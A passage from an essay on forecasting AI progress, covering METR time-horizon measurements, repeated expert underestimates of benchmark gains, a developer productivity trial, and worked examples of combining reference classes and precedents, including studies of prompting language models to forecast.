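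### A trend that got steeper

Newer measurements make the low forecasts look worse. The research organisation METR measures an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a one-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that take such a person an hour.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. A forecaster who extended that trend for a year would have expected a horizon of about 3.3 hours, and one who looked only at the newest models and chose a doubling time of four months would have expected eight. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's small corrections in March 2026 don't change this comparison.

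So a forecaster who ignored every reference class and followed the right series could still have been too low by a factor of more than three. METR can no longer measure the latest models well with this method. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more.

Experts have kept underestimating progress on benchmarks too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 people from industry, universities and policy who make new forecasts every month. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

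Forecasts from the same panel suggest that caution about AI is not a fixed trait of superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060 and the median AI expert in 2046. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by mid-2026 superforecasters gave 2047 for AGI and experts gave 2050, both assuming it arrives this century. The definitions and the people differ, so the dates aren't strictly comparable, but superforecasters no longer gave the later date.

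### Were base rates to blame?

Some of the tournament's teams did cite past overoptimism about AI in their written explanations of when advanced AI would arrive, which Hadshar quotes. One team said its main disagreement came from whether people projected recent trends or took "the long view" that 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI had overlooked the difficulties. Other teams cited Kurzweil's failed predictions, or driverless cars, where the last tenth of the problem took most of the work. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account of the tournament appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought many of his colleagues suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments.

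These people were using a reference class, roughly "times when AI looked exciting", most of which had ended badly. But they were explaining forecasts of AGI, and someone can expect AGI to arrive late and still expect test scores to rise fast. By contrast, the one explanation about MATH that Steinhardt quotes came from someone who had read about the 2022 miss and took it as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

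Forecasters would have had more reason to expect a jump on MATH if they had compared it with earlier benchmarks instead of earlier promises. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how scores on earlier benchmarks had changed after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as on MATH. The reader chose this example after seeing the MATH result, and nobody in the discussion had figures for a fair sample of benchmarks. Still, a forecaster could have collected those figures in 2021 without knowing much about AI.

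Ignoring the benchmark's own trend can't explain the 2021 error, because there was hardly any trend to follow. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH. Ajeya Cotra recalls on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the paper introducing the benchmark reported accuracy rising very slowly with model size. Anyone who extrapolated that slow rise would have predicted lower scores than the contest's forecasters did.

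In the forecasts for 2025, the trend mattered more. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and thought those who guessed too low on Cybench, a hacking test, had often failed to extrapolate its scores and said only that the test was hard. Many also expected AI companies to hide good results because a high score would bring unwelcome attention. Neither a base rate nor a trend line would have corrected that second mistake, which was about companies' motives.

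Forecasters can follow a trend and still miss if they extrapolate from a flat stretch of it, as some teams in the tournament did when predicting spending on training runs. Both groups predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost between $100 million and $180 million. Teams that gave low figures argued that costs had stayed near $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back. Cotra called the forecasts a massive underestimate and expected a run costing over $1 billion by 2025. The forecast for 2024 soon proved too low, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

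There is better evidence that unfamiliarity with the field made forecasts worse. In the tournament's first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, though Minerva had already reached 50%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to anticipate Minerva, which appeared around the time their first forecasts were due. They raised their forecasts later. Hypermind's forecasters made a similar mistake in 2022. Their median forecast for the MMLU score a year later was 72.5%, though Steinhardt had pointed out that just combining two existing methods should give about 74%. Starting from out-of-date results would have spoiled a forecast based on a trend line as easily as one based on a base rate.

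Knowing the field wasn't enough to forecast well either. Steinhardt helped create MATH, yet in 2021 he expected slower progress on it than the Hypermind forecasters did. The AI experts gave olympiad gold less than a one-in-ten chance. Another participant, who took the opposite side from McCluskey, wrote at Astral Codex Ten that most of those worried about AI had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning.

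The experts' smaller errors may also reflect their prior beliefs and inside knowledge. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many people in that movement expect powerful AI soon. Some people in the field also know results before the public does. One participant skipped the question about MMLU because he had seen GPT-4's score months early. If others in his position answered it, their accuracy was not evidence of better judgement.

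We can't separate these causes using the tournament's results. Superforecasters and experts differed in method, knowledge and what they already believed about AI, and the organisers didn't assign anyone a method. Forecasters also had to stop revising their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so superforecasters couldn't adjust to the news as they usually do. Some participants also complained that others did careless work, such as giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

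An experiment could separate at least some of the possible causes. The organisers would randomly assign forecasters to receive the benchmark's past scores, a table showing how earlier benchmarks had progressed, or a briefing on current research, then compare the groups' errors. Until someone does this, the evidence that base rates in general caused the underprediction looks weak. There is better evidence for two other causes, the superforecasters' poor choice of reference class and their outdated information, though even people who avoided both mistakes usually guessed too low.

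### Higher scores and slower work

Forecasting a test score correctly may not help much in predicting what AI does outside the test. The respondents whose benchmark forecasts for 2025 were so close expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but according to Epoch AI it grew about 4.8-fold. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, though tripling the correct one would still have produced only $19 billion.

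But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that such effects are harder to forecast partly because there is less good data to extrapolate. Revenue and public concern also depend on the choices of millions of people, which benchmarks don't measure.

METR found an even wider gap in a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they knew well (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, while economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. Tasks took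 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, yet they estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

Many of the programmers were using Claude models from the same generation as the one with a time horizon of an hour. The two findings are compatible because a computer can score most of METR's benchmark tasks, whereas the programmers had to write code that their projects would accept, which meant meeting unwritten standards too. Economists who predicted a 39% time saving may have assumed that success on tests meant success at work. However, the trial covered only 16 people on projects they already knew, so it provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

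The result was also soon out of date. In a larger trial with newer tools, which METR reported in February 2026, programmers from the first study finished about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial missed much of the work where AI might have helped most.

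## How can a close precedent and a reference class be combined?

People usually underestimated AI benchmark results, whether they relied on base rates, trends or knowledge of the field. Since each kind of evidence can fail, a forecaster may want to use several at once. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) proposed a general procedure in which a forecaster consults several reference classes, weights each by how relevant it seems, and then adjusts the result if she knows something important about the target.

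His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and how much you like Asian food all help predict how much you'll enjoy a meal, and together they suggest a Thai restaurant. But if you've just eaten a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour, you should expect to enjoy the meal less, however good the reviews are.

Tetlock likewise advises forecasters to start with an outside view and then adjust. The order needn't affect the arithmetic, but people tend to stay close to the number they started with, so starting from a base rate limits how far a vivid story can move the forecast.

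### Three base rates and one precedent

Suppose the student of electrification and her colleague want the probability that AI will double American productivity growth within 25 years. He has made three new lists of past technologies and counted how many on each had a comparable effect. The counts are invented:

| Class | Technologies | Comparable effect | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily promoted inventions | 200 | 4 | 2% |
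| Technologies used in most industries | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Technologies that firms adopted about as fast as AI | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The arithmetic mean of the three base rates is 17%. More than three quarters of that comes from the fast-adopted technologies, of which there are only five. An alternative is to use odds, where an event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and take their geometric mean:

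pooled odds = (odds of class 1 × odds of class 2 × odds of class 3)^(1/3)

As odds, the three base rates are 0.020, 0.111 and 0.667. The cube root of their product is 0.115, and odds of 0.115 correspond to a probability of about 10%.

She then adds electrification, her closest precedent, which did lead to a surge in productivity. She judges that she'd be three times as likely to find such a close precedent with that outcome if AI will cause a surge as if it won't. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by three, from 0.115 to 0.344, which raises the probability to about 26%.

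If they had started from the arithmetic mean of 17%, the same factor would have given 39%, so the method of averaging matters nearly as much as the precedent. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the three classes is correct and each is equally likely to be the correct one, but they have no particular reason to believe that.

Muehlhauser deliberately wrote "model combination" instead of "model averaging", and a commenter on his essay explains why. Monteith and co-authors found in 2011 that the standard Bayesian way of averaging models did worse in tests than cruder methods, because it assumes that only one model is correct. When they applied it to mixtures of models instead, it beat the cruder methods. A computer program can learn a good mixture from many past cases, but two people with one question about AI don't have those cases to learn from.

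### When the classes disagree

In a 2023 interview, Kahneman guessed that Flyvbjerg would tell a forecaster who can't decide which reference class to use to look at several. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they don't, the forecaster needs to think more, so it would be a mistake to average 2%, 10% and 40% right away.

Here the colleague might check the 2% and find that only 30 of the 200 promoted inventions reached a fifth of firms, as AI already has in the United States. All four successes are among those 30, so the base rate for inventions that got as far as AI is 13%, close to the 10% for technologies used in most industries. He might also notice that two successes in five cases are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%, so the rate for fast-adopted technologies is hardly in conflict with the rates for the other classes. With 13% in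 place of 2%, the pooled figure before she adds electrification rises from 10% to 18%.

Classes can also agree because they contain the same cases. The four successes among the promoted inventions may be the same four technologies that succeeded in most industries. Overlap also distorts the pooled figure. Using two nearly identical lists of promoted inventions instead of one, each with a base rate of 2%, would have lowered it from 10% to 7%. Doing the same with the list of fast-adopted technologies would have raised it to 15%.

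They may also have counted the precedent twice. Electrification is probably on all three of his lists, so its surge had already raised every base rate when she tripled the odds because of the same surge. If they take electrification off the lists, the base rates fall to 1.5%, 7.7% and 25%, and the pooled figure falls to 7%. Tripling the odds then gives 18% instead of 26%.

This would be less of a problem if she had based the factor on something she had learned about AI, for example that firms that reorganised around it were pulling ahead of firms that didn't. That would be new information, unless he had already used it to choose a reference class.

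### A class that barely applies

Suppose they add patented inventions of every kind, of which one in a thousand had a comparable effect. Most patents are for small improvements, so this class has very little to do with AI. But giving it the same weight as the others cuts the pooled figure from 10% to about 3%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 17% to 13%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive because it depends on ratios, and the odds for patents are over a hundred times lower than the pooled odds of the other three classes. A class with a base rate of zero, such as failed prophecies, would reduce the geometric mean to zero whatever the other base rates were.

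Weighting the classes can solve this, as weighting single cases does in a similarity-weighted average. If patents count a tenth as much as each of the other classes, the pooled figure is 9%. That figure therefore depends far more on the judgement that patents are nearly irrelevant than on how carefully anyone counts them.

### How far should knowledge of causes move a forecast?

Muehlhauser gives the speed of computer chips as a case where an inside view worked. The speed at which chips could do one calculation after another had risen for decades through several changes of design, so an outside view suggested it would keep rising. People who understood the chips' energy use and heat had reason to expect the rise to end around 2005, and it ended in 2004.

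A commenter who suspected hindsight asked whether anyone had predicted this, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser then checked the chip industry's forecasting reports. The reports had warned that some kinds of progress might stall between about 2003 and 2005, but the researcher found nobody who had predicted that they would. The reports from 2001 to 2005 also projected chip speeds that turned out far too high, and the industry didn't cut those projections sharply until 2007. The industry called the figures targets, not predictions, which partly excuses the error, but it kept publishing figures that didn't account for an obstacle it had correctly identified.

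### Sequence and cluster thinking

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (Karnofsky, GiveWell, 2014) describes two broader styles of reasoning in the context of comparing charities. *Sequence thinking* puts every consideration into a single model and accepts whatever conclusion follows. *Cluster thinking* looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the influence of the most uncertain ones. If a shaky argument implies that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than a shaky argument that the cause is ten times as promising.

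Forecasting from the causal story of one precedent resembles sequence thinking, and a long causal story can fail at any step. Karnofsky's example is Hanson's argument for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. The argument has ten steps, and Hanson gives each a probability of 50–80%. If each has a 65% chance, the chance that all ten hold is 1.3%. But if one step really has a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total falls to about 1 in 5 million, even if Hanson judged the other nine perfectly.

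A cluster thinker would limit how much the class of patents could mislead them, but would also limit the influence of a precedent that really is close. Karnofsky's version also demands more robust arguments for stranger conclusions, which he grants can encourage conformism. That demand would be a poor guide to a technology that really transformed the economy. Cluster thinking is also more a way of making decisions than of forming beliefs. Someone could use it to decide to prepare for an AI-driven surge without settling on 10% or 26%.

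Karnofsky uses both styles. He prefers sequence thinking for investigation and debate because others can see and attack each step. He also thinks it leads to deeper understanding, which people need to predict well in radically unfamiliar circumstances. He prefers cluster thinking for the final choice, but admits he finds it very hard to explain which outside views he is using and how he weighs them.

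### Many weak arguments

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician who had worked at GiveWell, made a related case in 2013. He used to look for one strong argument on each important question, but his views kept changing as new evidence came in. People whose views held up better seemed to rely on many weak arguments instead.

As an example, he listed six weak arguments that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's later earnings. One was that graduates in these subjects do earn more, and another was that employers treat the degree as a sign of intelligence. Each argument has a reasonable reply. If each reply independently has an even chance of defeating its argument, the chance that all six fail is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

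Sinick granted that the replies weren't independent and put his confidence at about 90%, but dependence can lower it much further. If there is a 30% chance that one hidden fault defeats all six arguments, the chance that they all fail is 31%. Sinick described an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, his colleagues are keen and impressive people are joining. All of this may be true only because the sector is in a bubble.

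Critics added that people can easily invent weak arguments for a conclusion they already like, and that they mostly hear arguments from their own side. Counting arguments also ignores how they relate to each other, since one good objection is enough to defeat a claim that depends on five things all being true.

Sinick replied that people should ask opponents for arguments, and that using both approaches works better than relying on weak arguments alone. He also suggested listing four to eight independent things one would expect to see if a claim were true, then checking for them. This resembles Campbell's defence of case studies, so a historian could apply it to the facts of a single precedent.

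### Can anyone check the weights?

Kokotajlo objected to the common practice of averaging some outside views and some inside views with weights chosen by intuition. He denied that Tetlock's advice or the forecasting tournaments supported this. Yudkowsky's worry about people who pick whichever reference class suits them applies to weights too. By changing the weights on the three original classes, the student of electrification and her colleague could get any pooled figure between 2% and 40%.

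They can partly answer this by publishing the weights. A critic can then quickly redo the sum with patents given a twentieth of the weight instead of a tenth, or see that lowering her factor of three to 1.5 would give 15% instead of 26%. If she reports only an overall impression of 26%, a critic can't tell which part of her reasoning to dispute.

Others can also score the weights once the outcome is known, but one outcome provides little evidence. A surge caused by AI would favour a forecast of 26% over one of 10% by about 2.5 to 1, while the absence of one would favour the 10% forecast by only about 1.2 to 1. Lovallo and colleagues could test their similarity ratings because studios release many films. Someone forecasting AI would have to use the same weighting rule on many smaller questions before the rule's record provided much evidence.

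### Do instructions to use base rates or analogies help?

Researchers can easily test forecasting methods on language models by asking the same model the same questions with different instructions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared 37 instructions with a plain request for a probability. They gave four models 100 yes-or-no questions whose answers became known in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

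They measured squared error on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. These are the changes for the instructions most relevant here, where a negative number is an improvement:

| Instruction | Simple comparison | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Give the frequency in similar cases | −0.019 | −0.014 |
| Start from a base rate, then adjust | −0.016 | −0.011 |
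| Use several reference classes | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.025 | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, which accounts for the connection between four models' answers to the same question, no instruction significantly improved the forecasts. The simple comparison treats those answers as independent, and it found small but statistically significant improvements from the instructions to use frequencies and base rates. Asking for analogies or several reference classes made no significant difference in either analysis.

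The Bayesian instruction made forecasts significantly worse in both. It told the models to begin with a prior probability and update it on specific information, which is almost the same as starting from a base rate and adjusting. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian reasoning without doing it. The forecasts were also bolder, averaging 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 points after the plain request. The models may have overestimated the strength of the specific information. The student of electrification could make the same mistake when she picks her factor of three.

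In a second study, the researchers added two reasoning models and combined several of the more promising instructions. No combination reliably helped, and a detailed instruction written by superforecasters made forecasts worse. None of the combinations included the instruction to reason by analogy, so the study doesn't show whether base rates and precedents work better together. Some questions, such as whether the temperature at a French weather station would be higher a week later, were a poor test of precedents. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

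*AlphaBet* (2026) follows this advice anyway, instructing its forecasting agents to start with the outside view and anchor their initial estimate on a base rate. This suggests that the method is well regarded, but it isn't evidence that the method improves forecasts.

The newest evidence on human forecasters comes from their written explanations. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment tournament. Unlike the earlier program, which looked for words such as "last" and "year", GPT-4o could respond to the meaning of a sentence. It found statistical reasoning, such as the use of a base rate, in only 19% of the explanations and causal reasoning in 77%.

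Forecasters who considered a question without looking at past events tended to be less accurate. Reasoning from analogies, from statistics, or from a mix of statistics and causes was not negatively correlated with accuracy.

Karvetski and colleagues expected forecasters who adjusted a baseline upwards to be less accurate, because earlier research had found such adjustments prone to optimism. Instead, these forecasters were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.15. Good forecasters may just be more likely to mention a baseline, so the adjustment itself may not have helped. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that it is usually a mistake to raise a base rate because of the particulars of a case.
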